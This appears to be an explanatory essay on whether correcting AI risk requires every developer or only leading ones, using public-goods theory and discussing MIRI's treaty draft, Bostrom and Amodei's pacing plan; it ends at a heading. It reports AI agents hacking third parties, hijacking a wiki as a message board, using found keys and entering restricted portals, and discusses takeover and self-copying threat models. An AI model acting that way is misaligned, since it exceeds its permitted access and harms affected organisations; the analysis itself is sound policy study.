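# Whether correcting AI risk needs every developer and jurisdiction or only the leading ones

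## What the question asks, and three ways in which protection can depend on many actors

Some researchers and governments worry that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, either because people use it to do harm or because a system acts in ways nobody intended. The likelihood depends partly on whether society would notice a dangerous system and stop it in time, and partly on whom society would have to stop. If one reckless developer can cause a catastrophe alone, every developer able to build a dangerous system has to behave well. But if the leading companies and states can contain the rest, their conduct may be nearly all that matters. There are positions in between, and the answer may differ by type of harm.

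Suppose five developers each have a system that sometimes breaks into other organisations' computers when it works for long periods without supervision. Four of the developers find the flaw, retrain their systems and limit what the systems can reach. The fifth does nothing. Knowing that four out of five have acted is little help in judging whether the world is safe. That also depends on whether a single flawed system can do catastrophic damage, or only adds a little to a total that many systems produce together. It depends too on whether the other four developers can detect and block what the fifth system does, and on how far behind them the fifth developer is, since a long lag gives everyone else time to prepare. If the fifth developer has put its model online for anyone to copy, persuading that developer to change course may no longer help much.

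The case is invented but close to real events. In August 2026 *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news article on the website of US Representative Ted Lieu, reported that systems from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all been involved in recent security incidents. Meta's model, which was still in development, hacked a third party's system after a testing company's configuration error let it reach the internet.

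### The terms

*Correction* here means noticing that an AI system or its developer is dangerous and preventing the harm, by technical fixes, rules, restraint or force. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company saw new kinds of failure that its tests had missed during limited internal use of a long-running model, so it paused access and built new tests from what it had learned. A few weeks later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company had slowed its scaling and paused some training for two weeks, partly because of an incident involving its systems and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Correction can be fast inside one company, but a company's procedures don't bind other developers. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes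 new procedures at OpenAI that give staff 30 minutes to establish that an alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they must halt the training run or evaluation at once.

An *actor* is any developer, government body or group able to build, run or modify AI at the capability in question. A military laboratory that runs a copied model is an actor, even if it has trained nothing itself. A *frontier developer* is an organisation whose best models are at or near the highest capability reached anywhere. OpenAI was one in August 2026, when it had preliminary evidence that its coming model Astra might cross the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. In the five-developer case, the cut-off is the dangerous capability itself, so all five count at first. As the best models improve, a developer can fall out of the leading group and still be able to cause the same damage, so "every capable developer"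 and "the leading developers" eventually refer to different groups.

An *open-weight model* is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, and then run and alter without the developer's permission. If the developer finds a flaw and publishes a repaired version, the old copies still work. The problem is worse when users want the flaw. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that others can retrain a released model to get round its built-in safeguards.

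*Misuse* is harm that people deliberately cause with an AI system, for example by using a chatbot to write scam messages. *Loss of control* is harm from a system that pursues ends its developers and users did not intend. The hacking by Meta's unreleased model is a small example. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), makes a similar distinction. It lists loss of control under malfunctions and has a separate category for systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market.

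### Sums, weakest links and best shots

A public good benefits everyone once it exists, whether or not they paid for it, and one person's use leaves no less for others. The standard theory assumed that the amount of a public good is the sum of what people contribute. In 1983 the economist Jack Hirshleifer extended the theory to two other cases.

He illustrated one of them, the weakest-link case, with an imaginary low-lying island called Anarchia, where each inhabitant builds a dike along their own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest dike and floods the whole island, so everyone's protection equals the smallest contribution. In the other, the best-shot case, the largest contribution decides the outcome and the rest are superfluous. The Richmond Fed, one of the US central bank's regional banks, gives asteroid defence as an example, because one successful interception protects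 everybody, however many other attempts fail.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, pictures all three cases as city walls. The strength of a wall may depend on the total labour that went into it, or on the height of its lowest point, or there may be several walls of which only the highest matters. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the efforts of three actors and G is the protection that everyone gets, the formulas are:

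- total effort: G = x₁ + x₂ + x₃
- weakest link: G = min(x₁, x₂, x₃)
- best shot: G = max(x₁, x₂, x₃)

Later work added cases between these. In the threshold case, contributions bring no benefit until their total passes a certain amount. *Global Public Goods* (Sandler, 2023) gives the example of early-warning systems for disasters. In the "weaker-link" case, the smallest effort counts most, but larger efforts also count. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives the example of pest control, where a country that does more than its most negligent neighbour still benefits from the extra effort, though each addition brings less. It also argues that the pure extremes are uncommon among global problems.

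The table shows how much protection results when the three actors make efforts of 2, 5 and 9, and what happens if the least or the most careful actor adds one unit. The threshold of 12 and the weaker-link weights are arbitrary choices for illustration.

| Rule | Protection from 2, 5, 9 | Lowest actor adds 1 | Highest actor adds 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 16 | 17 | 17 |
| Weakest link | 2 | 3 | 2 |
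| Best shot | 9 | 9 | 10 |
| Threshold (total above 12) | protected | protected | protected |
| Weaker link (0.6 × lowest + 0.3 × middle + 0.1 × highest) | 3.6 | 4.2 | 3.7 |

How well the same three actors are protected therefore depends on the rule. Under the weakest-link rule, ten of the sixteen units add no protection. Under the threshold rule, protection can survive the loss of some actors but not others, which matters for AI. The lowest actor could drop out and leave a total of 14, which is still enough, but losing either of the others would bring the total below 12. If the threshold were 15, losing any one of the three would end the protection. Whether "enough actors" means most of them or all of them depends on where the threshold lies.

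### Whom to help, whom to press, whom to leave alone

Under total effort, a unit of care is worth the same whoever supplies it, so it makes sense to get it from whoever can supply it at the lowest cost. Varian derives a corresponding legal rule, under which the party that can reduce the chance of failure at the lowest cost should face a penalty equal to the others' losses.

Under the weakest-link rule, all the attention should go to the actor at 2 until it reaches 5. After that, two actors have to improve together. The right response depends on why an actor's effort is low. Where a country lacks the means, Sandler recommends building its capacity with outside help from global institutions, partnerships or a dominant country, and notes that the helpers may each wait for another to pay. Where an actor has the means but prefers not to spend them, such help doesn't address the problem. Varian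 shows that simply making actors pay for failures is not generally adequate here, and that the law needs a standard of due care, with liability for those who fall below it.

Solving a best-shot problem means supporting the strongest actor, and it doesn't require any change from the weaker ones. The risk is that each capable actor expects another to do the work. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) argued that free riding should be greatest under the best-shot rule and least under the weakest-link rule, and their experiments supported this.

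That result sounds encouraging for weakest-link problems, and Hirshleifer was optimistic about them because an islander who skimps on the dike gets flooded too. However, *Flooding and the weak link game* (2012), an economics blog post, reports that in many experiments people settle on low effort because each expects someone else to skimp. The order of play probably explains much of the difference, since Harrison and Hirshleifer had their subjects move in sequence. Varian shows that when players can see earlier moves, the only equilibrium is the highest level of effort that all will match. When they move simultaneously, a range of matched efforts is stable, including zero. If this carries over to AI, a developer's willingness to spend on safety will depend partly on whether it can see its rivals doing so.

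It will also depend on how much the developer thinks safety is worth. In Varian's model, the actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost sets the reliability of a weakest-link system. A developer that thinks the danger is fanciful, or expects a large reward for being first, will see its own ratio as low, and its rivals' caution will not change that. When costs differ between actors, adding more of them makes a total-effort system more reliable but a weakest-link system less reliable, because any newcomer may have the lowest ratio.

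Weaker-link problems bring back the incentive to free ride. In one of Arce and Sandler's two-country examples, with steeply diminishing returns, one country contributes a single unit and the other nothing, although both would be better off if each contributed two. The first country's unit protects the second well enough that the second does better by adding nothing.

There is also a good objection to the island example. In *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*, Brooks points out that a worried islander can build a dike around all of their own land, including the side that faces the neighbour. On a square island divided between two people, this takes three lengths of dike where two would do if the neighbour cooperated. It is wasteful, but it protects the islander even if the neighbour is negligent. The weakest-link rule thus holds only where actors cannot protect themselves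 separately. For AI, the equivalent of the inner dike would be a way for a state to shield its own networks and population from a dangerous system built elsewhere, without giving up more than it was willing to.

### AI safety as a global public good

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest attempt to apply this theory to AI. It was written by researchers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the Beijing- and Singapore-based Concordia AI, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several other institutions. The paper starts from a market failure in which a company bears the whole cost of its safety measures while much of the benefit goes to others. It then applies different rules to different parts of safety work. Common standards for safety assessment depend on total effort, with participation broad enough that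 developers cannot simply move to a laxer country. Basic safety capabilities and monitoring follow the weakest-link rule, so every jurisdiction that develops or deploys AI needs them, because unsafe development anywhere could endanger everyone. Technical breakthroughs, for example in the formal verification of software, follow the best-shot rule.

The paper leans towards placing responsibility on the leaders. Blomquist and colleagues worry that if safety is called a global good, everyone will be responsible for it and so no one will take responsibility. They insist that broad cooperation must not weaken the accountability of the developers and states with the most power over the outcome. Some leading states might supply a good deal of safety out of self-interest, whatever others did, although the paper warns that uncoordinated moves by great powers could feed a race. A leader that shares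 its safety research with a laggard may also pass on some capability, because a method for seeing inside a model may both improve oversight and help someone build a more capable model.

This division of labour is sensible, but it leaves open how many actors are needed. The paper calls for minimum safety everywhere and special accountability for those at the top, without estimating how much danger would remain if only the special accountability were achieved. Its most useful advice is perhaps to match the remedy to the problem. Seeking an international agreement may waste time when a single organisation can carry out a safety measure effectively, and concentrating on individual firms wastes time when the measure needs international coordination.

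### Why misuse, loss of control and defence can follow different rules

Misuse comes close to a weakest-link problem when a single success can do great harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. A novice refused by four models can try a fifth, so whether that person gets help depends on the least careful developer. With fraud, each scam does limited damage and the harm accumulates, so four careful developers out of five may prevent a good part of it, depending on how many fraudsters switch to the fifth.

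Loss of control can be a weakest-link problem or a threshold problem. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, describes two ways humanity might permanently lose power to AI systems. In one, a single organisation deploys a highly capable system with the wrong goals. In the other, many businesses, though a small share of the total, deploy somewhat capable systems. The first makes every developer of highly capable systems a possible weakest link. The second looks more like a threshold, and correcting most of the developers might keep the world below it.

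Finding ways to make AI safe is a best-shot problem, meaning that the most successful effort determines the result. The research group AI Impacts (2016), using the economist Scott Barrett's categories, classed technical work on the safety of advanced AI with asteroid defence, since one country's success could serve all. It put restraint among governments in a different category, with nuclear non-proliferation, which depends on countries not doing something. Developers also have to adopt a safety method before it can protect their systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and better ones will not be enough without stronger incentives for developers to adopt them.

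Someone else may be able to stop that system, though. Sandler's examples of best-shot goods include diverting a comet and eliminating a rogue country. The danger from an uncorrected developer can follow the weakest-link rule while the power to shut that developer down follows the best-shot rule. In that case, much depends on whether the strongest actor can find the developer, and is willing to act, before the harm is done.

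## The case that every capable developer must be corrected

Some researchers think the strongest actor would never get that chance. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that if anyone built artificial superintelligence (AI much smarter than people at every mental task) with methods like today's, humans would go extinct. On *March to Stop Superintelligence*, a page of the book's website, they apply this claim to any company or group on the planet. They say one country cannot protect its people by passing a law at home, because work would continue abroad until somebody succeeded.

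### The premises behind "anyone"

Many technologies are dangerous, but few people conclude that a single builder could doom the world. Here the conclusion depends on four premises:

- Nobody knows how to make a superintelligence do what its builders want, so a careful builder would fail too.
- The harm would reach everyone, wherever the system was built.
- Nobody could undo it.
- No other system or defence could stop it in time.

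Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, defend similar premises in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They point out that an AI system's behaviour comes from an automatic training process rather than from developers writing it line by line. The process sets billions of numerical parameters, and nobody can adjust them by hand to give the system a particular goal. They expect the hardest problems to appear only once systems are so capable that people could not recover from a failure. They also think that once AI can do AI research, greatly superhuman systems might follow within months or a few years.

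If nobody can make a superintelligence safe, the only correction is not to build one. A developer with an excellent safety team would then be as dangerous as one with none, and nobody would have a friendly superintelligence to use against a hostile one. But someone who thinks a careful leader might solve the safety problem first can accept that the harm from an unsafe system would be global and permanent, and still deny that every developer has to stop.

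Much of the argument also depends on what counts as superintelligence. Scher and colleagues define it as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. One uncontrolled system that met this definition would clearly be enough to cause that, but it is less clear that the first dangerous systems will meet it.

### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom also argues that safeguards would have to cover everyone, but he does not assume that AI escapes human control. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back.

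Bostrom's main example is an alternative history in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery. Most people would never do it, but a few would destroy cities out of hatred, delusion or greed, or just to see what happened. Bostrom calls those who would do so even if they suffered greatly for it the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group, which would be over 8,000 people in a world of eight billion.

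The hypothesis is that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably intercept small groups, the world cannot reliably make states cooperate when vital interests are at stake, and people and states have the usual range of motives. He defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

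How many people it takes to cause a catastrophe depends on how much damage each attempt does. Bostrom imagines five semi-skilled people working for a year to make a weapon. If they build one small nuclear bomb, the great majority of cities might escape. If they instead make a germ that can kill billions from a single release, the problem is strictly a weakest-link one, and he expects civilisation to last only a few years.

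He considers milder remedies and finds them weak. Deterrence fails against people who don't mind being caught. Halving the number of would-be destroyers, the "apocalyptic residual", might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows in advance how destructive the technology will be. It may be about as likely to let one person kill a billion people as a million, and over most of that range half as many destroyers would still be enough to cause a catastrophe.

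The remaining option is prevention, which would require states to watch their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began preparing a mass killing. Bostrom illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck and software alerts human officers to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that it would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output. One state that refused to police its population would leave all the others exposed, so he adds global governance strong enough to compel it.

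All of this is conditional on the hypothesis being true. Bostrom leaves that open, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complains that critics often miss how narrow the claim is. Bostrom says universal surveillance would be necessary given something like the germ, which is different from saying the world needs it now.

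Bostrom's paper treats AI mainly as a different kind of vulnerability, in which a few powerful actors have strong incentives to do something dangerous. In a race to superintelligence, a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing its lead to a rival who accepts more risk. Surveillance of ordinary citizens would do little to prevent this. Agreement among the racers would help, and Bostrom thinks it is easier to change the attitudes of a few powerful states than those of nearly everyone in the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would cause mass destruction if they could. AI would be closer to his glass-and-battery case, in which individuals could make nuclear weapons from simple materials, if small groups could build or run dangerous systems cheaply.

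### The unilateralist's curse

A developer with good intentions can also cause a catastrophe. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) considered a group of people who all want the common good, where any one of them can take a step that affects everyone. They showed that if each person acts on their own judgement, someone will take the step more often than is best.

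Suppose five laboratories are each deciding whether to release a system whose true effect would be −10, on a scale where negative numbers mean net harm. Nobody knows this figure. The laboratories' honest estimates are −22, −15, −9, −4 and +3. The average, −9.4, is close to the truth, and four laboratories hold back, but the fifth goes ahead because it thinks the release would do some good. The outcome depends on the highest estimate, and the highest of several honest estimates is usually too high. Adding a sixth laboratory cannot lower the highest estimate but might raise it. If each laboratory has some independent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one does so approaches certainty as the number of laboratories grows.

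The curse is weaker when laboratories share evidence. If all five rely on the same tests, they will tend to be right or wrong together, so a lone optimist is less likely. The curse is also weaker if the optimist asks why the other four held back. Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position defer to the group. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that people's ordinary tendency to follow the crowd may already have some of the same effect. AI developers in a race have a commercial reason to resist that tendency.

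*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, points out that the original paper concedes that the historical record does not clearly support its principle. This is a good reason not to apply the principle to ordinary research or to most AI releases. It is weaker evidence against applying the principle to an irreversible step, because history contains only mistakes that humanity survived.

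### What the MIRI draft would demand

Scher and colleagues say that a halt must extend to all countries, and they have drafted an agreement to that effect. In late 2025, they estimated that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China paused together but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would probably catch up in a couple of years.

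The draft limits the computation that goes into training a model, which it measures in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. Signatories would have to enforce these rules within their borders:

- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers must report the run in advance, use only approved methods and obtain written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.
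- Below 10²² FLOP, developers need no permission.
- Nobody may use more than 10²³ FLOP to train an existing model further.

These limits are strict. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3, which has been described as near the state of the art in August 2025.

Signatories would also have 120 days to move every large cluster of AI chips into declared facilities, where inspectors could monitor it. "Large" means more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and still run existing models. A set of 16 would need about a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small undeclared cluster would take a long time to break the main limit.

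The two-year run would get shorter if training methods kept improving. The authors report that the computation needed for a given capability has fallen to about a third of its previous level each year. After five more years at that rate, the run would take about three days. The draft therefore bans research into more efficient general-purpose training, as well as into better AI chips.

States that stayed outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the equipment for making them. If there were credible evidence that any state, signatory or not, was trying to build superintelligence, a signatory could take "Protective Actions", which include cyber sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Except in emergencies, signatories would first try measures such as sanctions or an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could not use force to annex territory or change a regime.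 Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, likens the arrangement to the defensive military coalitions that former enemies have formed against urgent common threats.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect few holdouts if leaders understand the danger. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on the book's website, they observe that even North Korea, which built nuclear weapons in defiance of international law, has not used them on its enemies. They say a leader who did not believe in the danger would probably still not break a ban if the United States, China, Russia and other powers treated any attempt as a threat to their own survival. If one did, Yudkowsky and Soares would accept military force, citing the limited American strike on Iran in June 2025 as a precedent.

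North Korea is an awkward example for them because it built nuclear weapons, even though it refrained from using them, and building superintelligence is supposed to be fatal in itself. Scher and colleagues recognise this difference. They note that India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons despite the non-proliferation treaty, and they want stronger commitments for AI because even one failure would be unacceptable.

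### Who has to be covered and who has to agree

The draft has to cover everyone who could build superintelligence, but it doesn't need everyone's consent. Some parts depend on a few states and companies, and others on authorities almost everywhere.

| Part of the plan | How far it has to reach | Whose cooperation matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on superintelligence | Every country | The United States and China, which would press the rest |
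| Control of new chips | The supply chain | A few chip designers, manufacturers and equipment makers, and their governments |
| Inspection of large data centres | Every country that has them | The host governments |
| Search for small clusters | Wherever chips have already gone | Local police, regulators and sellers |
| Ban on research | Wherever skilled people work | Many governments, employers and researchers |

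Controlling new chips requires the fewest participants. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Existing chips are harder to control. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could find a data centre with 10,000 chips fairly easily, but are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect difficulty finding one with fewer than 100. Research is probably the hardest to control. The leading companies employ roughly 5,000 technical staff, and governments could perhaps keep track of them. A few people working on an entirely different approach with ordinary computers would be much harder to find.

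For the ban itself, the authors think a sufficiently worried coalition led by the United States and China could either bring in other potential developers or suppress their work. Bostrom similarly says his hypothesis allows for one dominant superpower imposing the necessary controls on everyone else. On both accounts, the danger follows the weakest-link rule, but a few strong states could provide the protection.

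Coercion works less well against one of the strong states. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They think either might risk war if it expected the rival to gain a decisive advantage. So the coalition could coerce a small holdout, but the agreement would still depend on China and the United States, the two states most able to break it, wanting to keep it.

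### Where the argument weakens

The first dangerous systems may do serious but limited harm. After the incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI could still pause some training and change its procedures. If later failures are also limited and correctable, society can correct developers one after another, and missing one will not necessarily be fatal. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that surviving weak systems is no evidence about a system strong enough to prevent correction. That reply is fair, but it limits the "anyone" claim to systems above some threshold, and nobody knows where that threshold is.

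Some scholars also doubt that even superintelligence would be decisive. Rendall and colleagues cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that countermeasures could protect a state's nuclear deterrent, and others who think spies would soon erase any lead. These doubts mostly concern whether one state could use AI to dominate another. They are less reassuring about a system that nobody controls, which Rendall and colleagues think could copy itself across the internet or persuade people to leave it running.

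The case also depends on how many actors can build the system. If only a few can, correcting the leaders covers everyone, and the unilateralist's curse is weaker. Bostrom accepts that when a dangerous technology still requires rare skills or equipment, screening the people who have them can reduce the risk and allow more time for other measures. But the number of capable actors may grow. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody can feasibly stop people from using open-weight models already in circulation. Their plan depends on halting training before a dangerous model exists, because controlling the use of a finished one would take far more invasive measures.

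Good defences would weaken the argument further. In Bostrom's scheme, a vulnerability closes once people can prevent unacceptable damage at a reasonable cost. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence will be enough, because biological weapons may be too difficult to defend against and attackers may get powerful AI before anyone has secured the computer systems that matter. They think it overwhelmingly likely that at least one new technology will be both catastrophic and too hard to stop. They support this judgement with examples, but most of the technologies it covers don't exist yet. Still, defenders would have to cope with every such technology, because an attacker needs only one they can't stop.

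### The danger of enforcing it everywhere

A power that can stop anyone from building a dangerous system could also be abused. The economist Robin Hanson (2018), in *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, was sceptical that the world is becoming more vulnerable in Bostrom's sense, and warned against relying too much on governance. Bostrom himself warns that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion or let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. He also warns that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, political progress might end, because no country would be left to show that a different system worked better. Even a surveillance system that governments built and kept in reserve would be "turnkey totalitarianism", since someone might later activate it.

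Part of his answer is that the system could be designed so that several independent bodies would have to consent before it operated, and each official would see only the information needed for a particular decision. He also argues that a careful project in calm times might make tyranny less likely, if it prevented a cruder one that a government would otherwise rush into during a crisis. Waiting is risky because such a system takes years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days to respond. He says that some added risk of totalitarianism could be worth accepting for protection against mass destruction. He doesn't claim that the overall balance favours surveillance, and says that the strength of his argument depends on how probable the vulnerability is. Someone who thinks it improbable has little reason to accept the added risk, especially as a worldwide tyranny might be permanent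 too.

Scher and colleagues reply that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might end up controlling an obedient superintelligence. Their scheme is also much narrower than the Panopticon. Inspectors would watch data centres and some researchers, and would leave nearly everyone else alone. But the scheme can stay this narrow only while dangerous training requires large numbers of specialised chips. Scher and colleagues say that if ordinary home computers became sufficient, monitoring them might not work and would certainly not be morally desirable.

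## The case that correcting the leading developers is enough

Most of that monitoring would be unnecessary if the conduct of a few companies determined the outcome. Here, as in most of this debate, "the leaders" means the American companies with the most capable models. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, Anthropic estimated that these companies were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones.

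People who think it is enough to correct the leaders often run three arguments together:

- Head start: the leaders reach each dangerous capability first, so the first failures are theirs to prevent.
- Influence: the leaders' methods, standards and market power pull other developers along.
- Protection: well-built AI in the leaders' hands can defend everyone against badly built AI elsewhere.

Of a head start, influence and protection, only protection would make it safe to leave a reckless developer uncorrected. A head start just gives everyone else time, and influence is a way of correcting the remaining developers.

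### A head start, and Amodei's plan for using it

The events of summer 2026 fit the head-start argument well. The agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) that broke into Hugging Face came from OpenAI, one of the most advanced developers. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists some of the other things OpenAI's agents did in those months. They took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, collected US Census data with access keys they had found online, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity.

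Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the next failure could be far worse. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers. He also thought AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because it increasingly helps build its own successors. If only the most capable models can do this much damage, the danger comes only from the companies that build them for now.

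His remedy is "pacing". Companies would go on training models but take long enough to make them safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He believes that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, because today's models are advanced enough to show researchers what goes wrong. The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

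1. Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company gives an outside team, for example from the evaluation group METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. The team checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments, reports incidents and examines how the company trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step alone and called on governments to require it of other frontier companies.
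2. Coordination among democracies. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would be legally difficult without government support.
3. Global coordination. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

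Amodei's third step goes beyond the leaders. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his essay's explanation that Chinese projects will run the same risks of losing control that American companies are carefully preventing. Amodei also says that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead, because otherwise Chinese projects could pull ahead. So even he does not think that correcting the leaders would be enough for long.

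The value of a head start depends on what has to be done before it runs out. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is far shorter than that, so the group thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

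The lead may also be less secure than it looks. Parrack warns that China or another state could erase much of it overnight by stealing a model's parameters, and that the leading companies are not on course to protect themselves against theft by a state. If a follower without safeguards reaches the dangerous level nine months after the leaders, the leaders' precautions will have delayed the first failure by only nine months.

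The proposal for embedded evaluators has also drawn doubts. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, but Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that they are there because the government requires it. He expects evaluators working inside Anthropic for much lower pay than its staff to end up applying for jobs there. This is a strong objection to a voluntary scheme but a weaker one to a legal requirement, which Amodei also wants. A legal requirement would not answer Karpf's wider complaint that Amodei favours rules that suit Anthropic.

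### Influence and the "race to the top"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei explains how he thinks one careful company can make the whole industry safer through a "race to the top". Other companies can adopt the safety methods a leader publishes. Rivals also copy responsible practices to compete for the talented people those practices attract, and detailed public analyses of risk help society oversee every company.

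Amodei's main evidence comes from recruitment. When a candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This mechanism is believable, but his account doesn't show how far the rivals' interest led to safer systems.

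Amodei says the race to the top does not mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that a company has more influence when it is ahead, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is therefore also drawing its rivals into a race to superintelligence. He believes even the best safety practice is woefully inadequate, which would make this a bad trade. He adds that, by Amodei's own account, a company in second place can still have some influence.

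Influence is enough only if every other dangerous developer wants something that it can get only by copying the leaders, such as the same recruits or customers. That is plausible for an American rival but much less so for a military laboratory. Anthropic reports that as of 2025 only 3 of the 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety test results. Customers may not exert much pressure either. They would prefer a system that doesn't deceive them, but one with dangerous aims might behave well in everyday work, giving them no reason to leave.

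Legislation could constrain companies that don't follow a good example voluntarily. In November Amodei proposed American laws on risk assessment, testing, embedded evaluators and the pace of development. One would make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next. Lifland's group estimates that this wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The law would not directly affect developers outside American jurisdiction.

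Anthropic makes a similar argument about states in *2028*. It says the political systems where the most advanced AI is built will shape the rules for its use, and it wants democracies to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, partly through tighter export controls on chips. If American and Chinese companies were about equally advanced, Anthropic expects that they would feel more pressure to release models without prudent testing, and that governments might hesitate to regulate them. It also thinks a large American lead offers the best prospects for working with China on safety.

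Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, expects China to reject any deal that would leave it permanently in second place. A lead might still be useful to the United States in negotiations, but China has little reason to agree unless the United States is willing to give some of that lead up.

### Good AI against bad AI

Influence would matter less if the leaders could defend everyone. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that good AI will keep bad AI in check, much as police forces and armies deal with dangerous people. He expects that if somebody builds a malicious system, a larger and better-funded group of well-meaning people will have better ones. Amodei doesn't go as far, but he also thinks well-directed AI will be among the best defenses against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously.

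Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China, and could therefore run several defending systems for every attacking one. The ratio could be higher if both countries use the same amount of computing power for research. For example, if the United States has nine units and China has one, and each uses half a unit for research, the United States has 8.5 left for running AI systems and China has 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1.

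Such a ratio helps only if the defenders can get to where the attack is. Police officers can enter a building and arrest someone, but an AI system that guards a hospital's computers can't switch off a hostile system in another country unless somebody has given it the means and the authority. The defending systems must also be trustworthy and in place before the attack, and defence must not be much harder than attack. The evidence on this last condition differs between computer security and biology.

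Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gave a more detailed account of what cautious leaders might do in *Racing Through a Minefield* (2022). The title compares AI development to a race in which anyone who steps on a mine hurts everybody. Cautious developers who were ahead could use the time to work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what their developers intend) and to test systems for danger. Once they had safe systems, they could deploy them quickly to fix the weaknesses that a dangerous system would exploit. They could also help governments find and stop dangerous projects elsewhere. Karnofsky therefore values a lead for the measures it allows, some of which involve correcting others.

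An older idea is that the first project to succeed could protect the world with one decisive step. Yudkowsky called this a "pivotal act", and in *AGI Ruin* (2022) he wrote that somebody would have to use a powerful AI system to prevent everyone else from building an uncontrolled one. As an illustration, not an actual plan, he described a system that destroyed all the world's advanced graphics chips. A pivotal act would make safety a best-shot problem, since one success would be enough. But Yudkowsky thought nobody knew how to build such a system safely, and he now campaigns for a worldwide ban.

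### The bad apple and the good apple

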